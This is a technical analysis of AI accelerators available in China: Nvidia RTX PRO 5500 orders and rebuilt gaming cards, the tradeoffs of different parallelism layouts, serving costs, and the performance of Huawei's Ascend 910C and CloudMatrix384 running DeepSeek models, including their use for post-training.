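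A week later, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported much larger orders for a single workstation card, the RTX PRO 5500. According to its unnamed sources, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards, and Chinese customers had ordered more than six million in total. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027.

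Almost none of these cards had reached China by early December. Nvidia planned to send samples that month and start commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). The million cards that the Financial Times counted must therefore be mostly other models. Bloomberg reported in November that buyers expected to receive about 1 per cent of their orders, or some 60,000 cards, within four months. One large buyer projected that a total of 700,000 would be delivered by the end of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

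*中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Chinese orders had passed ten million cards by 2 December, while Nvidia planned to make six million over the next one to two years. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have reason to order ten times what they need, so the order total probably exaggerates real demand. The 700,000 figure is a better guide to how many cards China will have, though it is one company's guess.

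Smaller companies are buying too. Weimob, which sells software for online shops, plans a cluster of about 5,000 cards and wants to rent out what it doesn't need, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). At the price the large companies agreed, about 11,400 dollars a card, the cards would cost about 57 million dollars. Tansun Technology, listed in Shenzhen, disclosed an order for 20,000 cards and warned shareholders that they might arrive late or in smaller numbers, according to the Korean journalist 권's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026).

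### The RTX PRO 5500 and the RTX 6000D

The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 GB of memory, 52 GB more than the RTX 5090 gaming card, and the same number of processing cores. Its list price is $17,999, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, so the Chinese companies would pay about a third less than that.

The export rules give a good idea of the card's speed, since the TPP limit of 4,800 for workstation cards allows at most 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its memory bandwidth is probably just under 1,400 GB per second. A Reuters report of September 2025, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives 1,400 as the limit Washington set that April and 1,398 as the bandwidth of the RTX 6000D, an earlier card for China. 권 describes the two cards as similar in performance. The same limit would explain why Nvidia cut the bandwidth of the RTX 5090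 D by a quarter in August 2025.

The table compares the RTX PRO 5500 with the models just below and above it, and with the H20. The figures for the two neighbouring cards come from Nvidia's specifications. Their 8-bit speeds are Nvidia's advertised "AI TOPS" divided by four, because AI TOPS count 4-bit operations on sparse matrices.

| | RTX PRO 5000 | RTX PRO 5500 | RTX PRO 6000 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
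| Memory | 48 or 72 GB | 84 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,344 | about 1,400 (estimate) | 1,792 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 516 | under 600 (estimate) | 1,000 | 296 |
| TPP | 4,128 | under 4,800 | 8,000 | 2,368 |

The RTX PRO 5500 may have twice the H20's arithmetic speed, which helps with long prompts, but it has only about a third of the memory bandwidth, which determines how fast a card generates text. At the prices Chinese companies agreed to pay, its bandwidth costs about $8 per GB per second, compared with $3 for the H20. If 700,000 RTX PRO 5500s arrive, together they will have a quarter of the total bandwidth of the roughly one million H20s that China had in early 2025, but up to 1.4 times the arithmetic speed.

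The RTX 6000D, which the Financial Times called the RTX Pro 6000D, was a similar card, and Chinese companies showed little interest in it. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to make 1.5 million in the second half of 2025, but some large companies ordered none. It cost around 50,000 yuan ($7,000) and was slower in buyers' tests than the RTX 5090, which smugglers sold in China for less than half the price. Companies were also waiting for the H20 to return and hoping that Washington would approve the B30A, a far more powerful chip. China's internet regulator then told them to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D.

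A year later the same companies were willing to pay 60 per cent more for a card that is hardly better. According to Stan's account of the Reuters report, this was because hopes of stronger chips had faded and computing power was still in short supply. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX 6000D, and its price in China has doubled, according to 권. The RTX 5090 is no longer the cheap alternative. Custom versions start at 8,500 dollars, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a summary of a Tom's Hardware article. That is 266 dollars per GB of memory, compared with 136 for the RTX PRO 5500.

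### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

An ordinary RTX 5090 is too bulky for a server that holds eight cards. Fox and Lion describes leaked video of Chinese workshops removing the processor and memory from these cards and soldering them onto new boards with a "blower", a fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the server. Tom's Hardware estimated from the video that workshops convert thousands of cards a day. Even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 a year, which seems high given that the Financial Times counted little more than a million cards of all kinds.

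Workshops also rebuild the RTX 4090, usually with 48 GB of memory instead of 24. This doubles the size of the model that a server can hold but doesn't make the card read its memory any faster. The number of cards needed for the weights alone shows how much memory matters:

| Model | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | RTX 4090 (48 GB) | RTX PRO 5500 (84 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit (356 GB) | 12 | 8 | 5 |
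| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit (671 GB) | 21 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (850 GB) | 27 | 18 | 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,560 GB) | 49 | 33 | 19 |

An operator needs memory for the KV cache as well as the weights. Eight RTX PRO 5500s have 672 GB, so R1's weights at 8 bits would leave only 1 GB for the cache. A server with eight of these cards can hold R1 comfortably at 4 bits, and three of these servers can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro with about 450 GB to spare.

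### Joining cards without fast links

H20s in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's GPU-to-GPU connection, at up to 450 GB per second in each direction. The gaming and workstation cards have to use PCIe, which delivered 25 GB per second on the RTX 4090 and 53 on newer PCIe 5.0 cards in Yang and colleagues' tests. Nvidia's standard driver also prevents RTX 4090s from writing directly into each other's memory, so their data has to pass through system memory.

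How much this matters depends on how the operator divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits every matrix across all the cards, so each card computes part of the result for every token. The cards then have to add up their parts twice in each layer, once after attention and once after the experts. They usually do this by passing partial sums around a ring, and each of N cards sends

data per exchange = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the token's vector

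R1's vector takes 14 KB at 16 bits, so each of the eight cards sends 25 KB per exchange. The 122 exchanges across 61 layers add up to 3.1 MB per card for each token.

Pipeline parallelism gives each card several consecutive layers. A card sends the token's vector to the next card only once, after finishing its layers, so it sends 14 KB per token instead of 3.1 MB.

Ant Group uses expert parallelism for decode. In this layout, each token goes to nine experts at 8 bits per number and comes back at 16 bits, counted the way Zhao and colleagues did for DeepSeek-V3. The total is 11 MB per token over the 58 layers with experts, or 1.4 MB per card when divided among eight cards.

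For a prompt of 32,000 tokens on eight cards, the amounts are:

| Layout | Sent by each card | Time on RTX 4090s | Time on PCIe 5.0 cards | Time on H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 98 GB | 3.9 s | 1.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Expert parallelism | 45 GB | 1.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | 0.5 GB | 0.02 s | 0.01 s | 0.001 s |

Eight RTX PRO 5500s at half their maximum speed take about a second to do the arithmetic for this prompt, not counting attention. With tensor parallelism, they would spend longer exchanging data than computing. Pipeline parallelism nearly eliminates the time spent exchanging data if the operator splits the prompt into chunks so that all the cards work at once, as LMSYS's engineers did with V4-Pro on H20s.

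### How fast a server of eight cards could be

Buyers of the RTX PRO 5500 have not published speeds, so its speeds have to be calculated. The calculations assume R1 at 4 bits, conversations of 8,192 tokens and a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second. The results are upper limits, and real software will run slower.

For one user, the amount of data hardly matters, because 3.1 MB crosses PCIe 5.0 in well under a tenth of a millisecond. But each exchange also has a fixed delay. If that delay is 50 microseconds, 122 exchanges add 6 milliseconds to every token. With tensor parallelism, all eight cards read their memory at once, which takes only about 2 milliseconds, so the maximum speed is about 120 tokens per second. With pipeline parallelism, only one card reads at a time, and the maximum is about 70. The seven extra cards provide memory the model needs, but they make it less than twice as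 fast for a single user. Both speeds are far above the 20 tokens per second that suit a reader.

With many users the ranking changes:

| Layout | Conversations | Output tokens/s per user | Total output tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Tensor parallelism | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Pipeline parallelism | 256 | 5.5 | 1,400 |
| Expert parallelism | 256 | 17 | 4,300 |

A pipeline of eight cards needs eight groups of users to keep every card busy. With 256 conversations, each group has 32, which together use nearly two thirds of the experts in every layer. Each card therefore reads most of its weights eight times to generate one token for every user. With expert parallelism, all 256 conversations are processed together and each card reads its experts once. Pipelining puts the least traffic on this card's slow links, but it requires more reads from its slow memory.

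Expert parallelism works over PCIe as long as the cards share a server. At 32 conversations per card, exchanges between cards take about 7 of the 60 milliseconds needed for each token. PCIe 5.0 is about as fast as the 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection in Zhao and colleagues' calculation. But if the experts were spread over several servers, each card would need its own network connection of that speed, which would add a good deal to the price.

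Predicting extra tokens should help more here than on Ant's busy H20s, which had no arithmetic capacity left for wrong guesses. The RTX PRO 5500 has plenty of spare arithmetic capacity when it computes experts, but not when it computes attention. If it predicted one extra token per step, and those predictions were accepted about as often as DeepSeek reports, the ceiling would rise from 17 to about 22 tokens per second.

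A mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism suits larger groups of cards. For example, three servers with eight 48 GB RTX 4090s each have 1,152 GB of GPU memory in total, enough for R1 at 8 bits. Each server holds a third of the layers and splits them across its eight cards with tensor parallelism, and the servers form a pipeline. Only 14 KB per token passes from one server to the next, which an ordinary office network could carry. If each exchange between cards in a server takes 100 microseconds because the data goes through system memory, one user gets at most about 60 tokens per second.

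This arrangement is weaker at serving many users at once. Tensor parallelism stores a full copy of DeepSeek's compressed cache on every card, so the 480 GB left over holds only 60 GB of distinct cache. That is enough for about 100 conversations of 8,192 tokens, or fewer once working space is subtracted.

### What a service would cost

Eight RTX PRO 5500s at 11,400 dollars each cost 2.60 dollars an hour when the price is spread over four years. Doubling this to cover the rest of the server, the network and electricity, as for the H20, gives 5.20 dollars. If real software reaches half the ceiling for expert parallelism, the server generates 7.7 million tokens an hour, at about 67 cents per million. Separate servers for prompts would raise this only to roughly 80 cents, because these cards process prompts quickly. On the same assumptions, Ant's H20s came to about 60 cents.

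The costs are close, but Ant's users get 21 tokens per second, while users of the RTX PRO 5500s would get eight or nine. Serving fewer people at once barely helps, because even 64 conversations use most of the experts, and the cards still have to read them. To reach 20 tokens per second, the operator would have to spread the model over more cards, which could easily double the cost. Two dollars per million tokens would still be acceptable for a company's internal use or for work that can wait, such as sorting documents overnight. At that price, the service would be harder to sell to the public against a competitor with H20s.

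The servers in a cluster can each serve a model independently. Weimob's 5,000 cards would fill 625 eight-card servers, each running its own copy of R1 for its own users. Slow connections between servers would hardly matter, which helps explain why the large buyers want the cards mainly for running models.

### Missing software support

A vLLM forum user couldn't start DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight RTX 4090s. A lack of memory didn't cause the failure, since the cards had 384 GB in total and the model's experts take only 140 GB at 4 bits.

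New models depend on kernels, small programs written for the circuits of a particular chip. Developers write these first for Nvidia's data-centre chips, and gaming cards often can't run them, even if they are of the same generation. The RTX 4090 has no circuits for the 4-bit floating-point format of V4-Flash's weights, so software has to expand the weights before multiplying.

The reply in *Seeking Help* mentions successful installations of the unofficial vLLM version on four RTX PRO 6000s and on the RTX 4090, but warns that the model's 4-bit component for finding relevant earlier text may need further fixes. The evidence for the RTX 4090 is weak. The reply seems to come from the forum's automated assistant, and it says the patches are for "SM120", Nvidia's code for the newer RTX cards, while the RTX 4090's code is SM89.

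The RTX PRO 5500 is in a better position because it has the same processor design as the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, so patches for those cards should work on it with few changes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can also write their own kernels, as Ant did for the H20. A company like Weimob will depend more on code that others publish.

### Fine-tuning and training

Fine-tuning suits these cards better than serving, because it involves a lot of arithmetic and can use a pipeline without rereading the experts every few tokens. With the frozen weights at 4 bits, LoRA on R1 needs under 500 GB, which fits on one server of eight RTX PRO 5500s. One pass through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.5 quintillion operations, and the server can do at most 2,400 trillion per second at 16 bits. The job takes 40 minutes at a quarter of that speed, or under two hours at a tenth, the fraction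 Tencent's H20s reached. The KTransformers machine would need almost three days.

Full-parameter fine-tuning of R1 needs 10.7 TB of memory, or at least 128 cards, before counting the memory for the text being processed. Weimob's planned cluster would have many times the memory required. It would also need software that keeps hundreds of cards running without errors and a fast network between its servers. Nobody has published such a run on these cards.

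Liu reports in The Information's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other large companies have nevertheless found they could train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. According to 정's summary, these were early tests of pretraining with small models, and connecting so many cards raises power consumption and running costs. Pretraining is the most demanding kind of training, so full-parameter fine-tuning of a small model looks quite feasible. The tests are much weaker evidence about a model the size of R1, which must be divided among more than a hundred cards before training can begin.

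## Huawei's Ascend 910C: serving DeepSeek-R1 on a 384-chip machine

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 of the company's Ascend 910C accelerators through a network fast enough for hundreds of them to work on one model together, which makes up for much of what each chip lacks. Gaming and workstation cards exchange data more slowly, which limits how many of them an operator can usefully spread a model across.

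### 384 chips on one network

The 910C, Huawei's flagship of 2024, has two identical dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, each with 24 matrix cores according to Zuo and colleagues. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives a peak of 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the older 910B, which also has 24 matrix cores. A 910C should therefore reach about 750 trillion, and twice that in INT8.

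| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | about 1,500 | 1,979 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | about 750 | 989 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,200 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Link to chips in the same server, each direction | 392 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Link to chips in other servers, each direction | 392 GB/s | typically 50 GB/s |

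The machine has 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs and four Huawei CPUs. The servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks hold switches. The main network, the Unified Bus, has enough capacity for every chip to send at full speed at once. Reading from a die in another server is only 2 per cent slower than reading from one in the same server, and takes 0.7 microseconds longer to start. Copper cables lose too much signal over the distance between racks, so Huawei uses optical fibre. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that one machine needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back.

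This network suits a mixture-of-experts model, which constantly sends tokens to its experts and back. When Ant Group spread the experts over more servers, its H20s had lower throughput. On CloudMatrix384, however, it hardly matters which server holds an expert, so an operator can put each expert on its own die.

### How the serving system works

Zuo and colleagues divide the machine into three pools. The first processes prompts in groups of 16 chips, and the second generates answers on a group of 160 chips. The third is the servers' CPU memory, which stores the KV cache of earlier texts for reuse.

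Many serving systems send a returning user to the server that still holds the user's cache, because fetching it from elsewhere takes too long. On CloudMatrix384 any chip can fetch the cache over the Unified Bus, so the scheduler can choose any free chip. The wait for the first token fell by 34 per cent when half of a prompt was already in the cache, and by 59 per cent when 90 per cent was. Fetching the cache over the ordinary data-centre network instead of the Unified Bus cut prefill throughput by up to a third. The pool can also hold whole models. The researchers estimate that a group of chips can load R1 from it in about five seconds, compared with more than five minutes from cloud storage, which helps a provider that offers many models.

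During prefill, prompts of different lengths could leave some chips idle while others finish. The software therefore joins the prompts end to end and divides the tokens equally among the dies, except in the core of attention, where each die handles some of the attention heads for all the tokens. It also processes two half-batches at once, so that one can use the matrix cores while the other's data moves between chips. This overlap raised prefill throughput by 23 to 31 per cent. The software then sends the finished cache to the decode chips over a second network, so that the transfer doesn't delay answers in progress.

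Decode uses 160 chips, which have 320 dies, and each die holds one expert per layer. Of these dies, 256 hold R1's routed experts, 32 hold copies of the shared expert, and 32 hold extra copies of popular routed experts.

Spreading the experts this widely lets each one process tokens from many users at once. In the main decode test, each chip handled 96 conversations, so 15,360 conversations shared one set of experts. Each step processed up to 30,720 tokens, because it also checked one predicted token per conversation, and each routed expert received 960 tokens on average. A 910C needs about 235 tokens per expert to keep its INT8 circuits busy, so reading the experts' weights no longer limits the speed, even when the software splits the batch in half.

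Spreading the experts across many dies adds communication between them. To reduce it, each die converts a token's vector to INT8, which shrinks the message from 14 to 7.5 KB, and then writes it directly into the receiving die's memory. With the experts on 256 dies, sending the tokens out takes 152 microseconds and collecting the results takes 149. DeepSeek's own software takes 194 and 360 microseconds for these steps on H800s.

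Decode also overlaps two half-batches. Two thirds of each die's cores compute attention for one half while the remaining third handles the experts for the other. The gain is only 6 to 9 per cent, compared with the 35 per cent that the SGLang developers reported on H100s, because the machine's fast network leaves less waiting time to fill with computation.

#### Converting R1 to INT8

The 910C has no circuits for FP8, R1's original format, so Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI cloud company, converted the model to INT8 without retraining it. Each token's vector and each output channel of a weight matrix has its own scale factor. A few extreme values could still make a scale so coarse that most other numbers round to nearly the same value, so the conversion first spreads out the extreme values. Sensitive parts, such as some normalization layers and routers, stay at 16 or 32 bits.

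The researchers tested the INT8 version and DeepSeek's own service on the same 16 benchmarks. The INT8 version scored lower on 11 and higher on five, but its largest loss was 0.7 points, on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. It scored 71.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.8 for DeepSeek's service, and 79.0 against 78.1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. These small differences in both directions look like noise. None of the 16 benchmarks tests very long prompts or work as an agent, where small errors are more likely to accumulate.

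### The measured speeds

The test used 256 of the machine's 384 chips. Decode ran on 160 of them and prefill on the other 96, in six groups of 16. Zuo and colleagues measured the two stages separately, so the results do not come from a complete service under load.

In prefill, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second with 4,096-token prompts. The paper's abstract gives 6,688, but that is a projection for the ideal case in which every expert receives the same number of tokens.

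Decode speed depends on the length of the text and on how fast each user's answer should appear:

| Limit on time per token | Prompt and answer length | Conversations per chip | Output tokens/s per chip | Output tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,024 + 1,024 | 128 | 2,733 | 21 |
| 50 ms | 2,048 + 256 | 112 | 2,360 | 21 |
| 50 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 96 | 1,943 | 20 |
| 30 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 24 | 974 | 41 |
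| 15 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 8 | 538 | 67 |

A user can therefore get an answer more than three times as fast, but each chip produces little more than a quarter as many tokens. A provider could sell this as a premium service for reasoning models. At 67 tokens per second, a draft of 10,000 tokens takes two and a half minutes instead of eight.

The 1,943 figure is based on the assumption that the main model accepts 70 per cent of predicted tokens. This seems fair, since Huawei's cloud division reports 70 to 90 per cent for most of its traffic.

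### The comparison with the H100 and H800

Zuo and colleagues conclude that their system uses its hardware more efficiently than published systems on Nvidia's H100 and H800. They took the Nvidia results from other publications rather than running those chips themselves. Their measure is throughput divided by the chip's peak 8-bit speed:

efficiency = tokens per second ÷ trillion operations per second (TFLOPS)

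The first four rows below show their figures. The last row applies the same formula to Ant Group's H20 service at its Pro level, which has the same 50-millisecond limit.

| Chip | Input tokens/s | Output tokens/s | Input tokens/s per TFLOPS | Output tokens/s per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| H800, DeepSeek's service | 4,026 | 1,850 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
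| H800, DeepSeek's test run | 7,839 | 2,325 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| H20, Ant Group | 2,060 | 675 | 7.0 | 2.3 |

By this measure the H20 easily beats every other chip in the table, although it produces only about a third as many tokens as the 910C, because dividing by arithmetic speed favors chips with low arithmetic speed. The measure is particularly misleading for decode, which also depends on memory bandwidth. Per GB/s of bandwidth, the H100 is slightly ahead, generating 0.65 tokens per second to the 910C's 0.61.

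Raw throughput is more useful to a buyer. The 910C's throughput is 90 per cent of the H100's for input tokens and 89 per cent for output tokens. The settings differed slightly. The H100 handled 128 conversations per chip, compared with 96 for the 910C, and took about 56 milliseconds per token, which is over Huawei's limit. The row for DeepSeek's service is the least useful comparison because it averages real traffic, while Huawei's numbers come from a test with prompts of one fixed length.

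All the authors work for Huawei or SiliconFlow, which helped write the software, so these are a manufacturer's figures for its own product. They are plausible, since the chip has enough bandwidth and computing power to reach them and Huawei describes the methods in detail. But they show what Huawei's engineers can achieve with the machine, and a buyer may get much lower performance.

### xDeepServe, Huawei's commercial service

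Huawei Cloud uses CloudMatrix384 to sell access to open models, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), by the xDeepServe team, describes xDeepServe, the software behind the service.

The team reports a peak of 2,400 output tokens per second per chip, 24 per cent more than Zuo and colleagues measured at the same 50 milliseconds per token. The team's test conditions were easier because prompts and answers had 2,000 tokens each, all prompts were processed before decoding began, and the main model accepted 90 per cent of predicted tokens. At 70 per cent acceptance, the same run would have produced about 2,150 tokens per second per chip.

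A second test, on all 384 chips, reached the same rate per chip with attention and experts on separate dies. It used 480 dies for attention and 288 for experts, and served 46,080 conversations at once while other servers processed the prompts. Longer texts slow attention but don't change the experts' work per token, so separating the two lets an operator add dies where they are needed.

The team's production example is closer to what customers experience. It ran on 16 servers, or 128 chips, half for prefill and half for decode. Prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and went up to 64,000, and answers averaged 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and then received 29 tokens per second. The team doesn't report how many users this installation served, so its cost per token is unknown.

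Prefill depends less on fast links than decode does, so it can also run on the older 910B. Huawei can therefore keep its older chips in use and reserve the 910Cs for decode.

#### What can go wrong at this scale

When a model is spread over hundreds of dies, each die must wait for the slowest. In one R1 layer, the most popular expert received 30 times as many tokens as the average. xDeepServe counts the tokens sent to each expert, copies the busiest experts to spare slots and divides their work among the copies. This made processing more than 40 per cent faster in the team's test. Python's automatic memory clean-up also contributed to delays of over 100 milliseconds, so xDeepServe now runs it at scheduled times.

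One broken chip can stop a whole decode group. At first, Huawei restarted the entire installation after a fault. Newer versions restart prefill and decode separately, and a decode group can continue on fewer chips as long as at least one copy of every expert survives. After a brief network fault, all the dies go back one step and repeat it.

### Ascend software outside Huawei

Most buyers will not have Huawei's engineers to tune their systems. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes the experience of a user at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, with running a new model. The user had one server with 16 Ascend 910 devices of 64 GB each and used vLLM-Ascend, a version of vLLM for these chips.

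Yu served two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash: one that graded other models' answers, and one extended to read medical images. Getting both to work took twelve changes to the source code. Some errors stopped the program at the start, and another silently corrupted the output when the model's layers were split between two groups of devices. Yu had to switch off several features meant to increase speed, and predicting extra tokens was the least stable feature. Under sustained load, hardware faults occasionally stopped the service, so a separate program had to monitor and restart it.

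Both versions eventually worked, and the image-reading model's scores matched or exceeded those from its original software. Yu's experience doesn't contradict Huawei's results, because the machine, model and software were all different. But it suggests that a small team should expect weeks of engineering where an Nvidia user might need an afternoon, at least for a new model with an unusual design.

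The choice of software also greatly affects speed. The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025), on serving software from the online retailer JD.com, reports that R1 on the 910B averaged 12 times the throughput with xLLM as with vLLM-Ascend, and 1.7 times the throughput with MindIE, Huawei's own package. JD.com's engineers were testing their own product, and vLLM-Ascend has developed since, but a twelvefold gap is larger than any plausible difference between chips of the same generation.

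Huawei has tried to attract more outside developers. It made CANN, the basic software for Ascend chips, fully open source at the end of 2025, and more than 3,500 developers now work with it each month, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Yu ran into these problems half a year after the release, so open code alone has not removed them.

### Power and price

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis put the machine's total power at 559 kilowatts, almost four times that of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. The Financial Times reported that month that Huawei's machine cost about $8.2 million and Nvidia's about $3 million.

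| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations/s) | about 290 | 180 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Reported price | 8.2 million dollars | 3 million dollars |

Huawei's machine has more total hardware than a 72-chip GB200 system, but the two generate text at about the same rate. With prompts of around 2,000 tokens, Huawei's 384 chips would produce 906,000 tokens per second if all of them did decode at 2,360 tokens per second each. Seventy-two GB200 chips would produce 964,000 at the per-chip rate of 13,386 that LMSYS measured. The GB200 has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C lacks, and the test conditions differed in other ways.

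A token therefore takes about four times as much electricity on Huawei's machine as on Nvidia's. A million output tokens need 0.17 kilowatt-hours for decode, compared with 0.04 on Nvidia's, a difference of about one cent at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra power matters more where the grid cannot supply it, since a thousand of Huawei's machines would draw 559 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

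Spread over four years, the purchase price of 8.2 million dollars comes to 234 dollars an hour, compared with 45 for electricity. With some allowance for cooling and upkeep, the total is about 300 dollars an hour, or 78 cents per chip. For requests like those in Ant Group's tests, with 4,096 tokens in and 1,536 out, a chip averages about 1,000 output tokens per second, including the time spent on prefill. A million output tokens then cost 21 cents, compared with about 60 cents on Ant's H20s.

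This estimate relies on a price reported in the press and on speed tests at full load. But even at half the speed, a million tokens would cost about 42 cents, so the 910C can clearly serve many users at a bearable cost. Nvidia's rack would probably be much cheaper per token, but Chinese companies cannot freely buy it.

However, the cost is this low only with many users. In Zuo and colleagues' decode group, 15,360 conversations shared the experts, and a company with a few hundred employees could not fill even a small part of that capacity. It would do better to buy tokens from a cloud provider, or to run a single server with eight 910Cs at a higher cost per token.

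### Room for newer models

A server with eight 910Cs has 1,024 GB of memory, enough for R1 in INT8 with about 350 GB left for the cache. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 850 GB, also fits if the software can keep the experts at 4 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs two servers at 4 bits, or three if the software has to store it in INT8. The full 384-chip machine could hold more than 30 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits.

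Providing software for newer models is harder than providing enough memory. *ASAP* (2026) describes a system that runs prefill for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32 of CloudMatrix384's dies, half for attention and half for experts. The cache had so little memory that the developers limited each device to texts of 8,000 tokens. V3.2 has about as many parameters as R1, so models much larger than these will need many more dies per copy to handle long prompts.

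### The Ascend 950 and its successors

In September 2026 Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip machines, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A few weeks earlier, 陶 had reported more than 750. A thousand machines contain 384,000 chips. If all of them served R1 at the rates in Huawei's tests, with requests like Ant's, they could handle about 19 million conversations at once, slightly more than a million H20s could. Some of the machines train models instead, so the real serving capacity is lower.

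Huawei's next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, uses the new Ascend 950 chip. 陶 describes a 1,024-chip version that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, and says the design can grow to 8,192 chips. The quoted speed of one quintillion 8-bit operations per second seems to be for the smaller version. Each chip would then perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second, a third less than the 910C does in INT8.

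The 950 is still the better chip for new models because it can calculate in FP8 and, at twice the speed, in 4-bit formats. DeepSeek's models would no longer need conversion to INT8, and models with 4-bit weights could use the faster 4-bit arithmetic. When Huawei announced the chip in September 2025, it planned one version for prefill, with 1,600 GB per second of memory bandwidth, and another for decode and training, with 4,000 GB per second. The lower bandwidth does not slow prefill much.

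Huawei has also presented a machine with the next chip, the Ascend 960. The machine places the optical transceivers close to the processors, which should reduce the network's power use.

Customers can already rent the Ascend 950 through Huawei Cloud, which scheduled the service to start in China on 30 September 2026 (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026) and opened it to customers abroad on 30 November (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). A company in Southeast Asia or the Gulf can therefore use Huawei's newest chips without importing any, though the US warning about Ascend chips may deter it.

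## Fine-tuning and post-training on Chinese chips

In 2026, engineers in Shenzhen used Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The year before, DeepSeek had reportedly failed to train a model on Ascend chips. Training requires more of a chip and its software than serving does, because it changes the model's weights instead of only reading them.

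### What training adds

Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight affects the error. This pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the software either stores them, which takes memory, or computes them again, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

Full-parameter training of V4-Pro needs 25.6 TB of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, compared with about 0.85 TB for serving. Four of those 16 bytes hold a more precise master copy of each weight. Without it, many small updates would vanish, because a 16-bit BF16 number has so few digits that adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5. Rounding errors matter more in training than in serving because they enter the weights and affect every later step.

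Training also needs long periods without a fault. All the chips wait for each other at every step, so one broken chip stops the whole job. If each chip failed once every three years on average, a job on 1,000 chips would stop about every 26 hours and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

Finally, training needs a backward kernel for each operation in the model, in addition to the forward kernel used for serving. A chip can therefore run a new model on release day but still be unable to train it.

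### The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The Shenzhen government was the first to announce the V4-Pro run. On 5 June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cited a government post as saying that a team had updated all of the model's parameters on at least 1,000 Huawei chips. Huawei worked with the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in the city. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* called this a real result for the chip but criticised the announcement for giving no benchmarks, duration or efficiency figures.

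The institute's own report, *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), followed in July and filled in much of this. It describes training V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. The models had to turn a description of a business problem into a program that a standard solver could run.

The 1,000 "chips" in the government post may be only about 500 complete 910Cs. Li and colleagues count processors with 64 GB of memory each, which must be single dies because a complete 910C has two dies and 128 GB, and the post may have counted the same way. Either way, the job needed more than one CloudMatrix384, which has 384 chips, or 768 dies.

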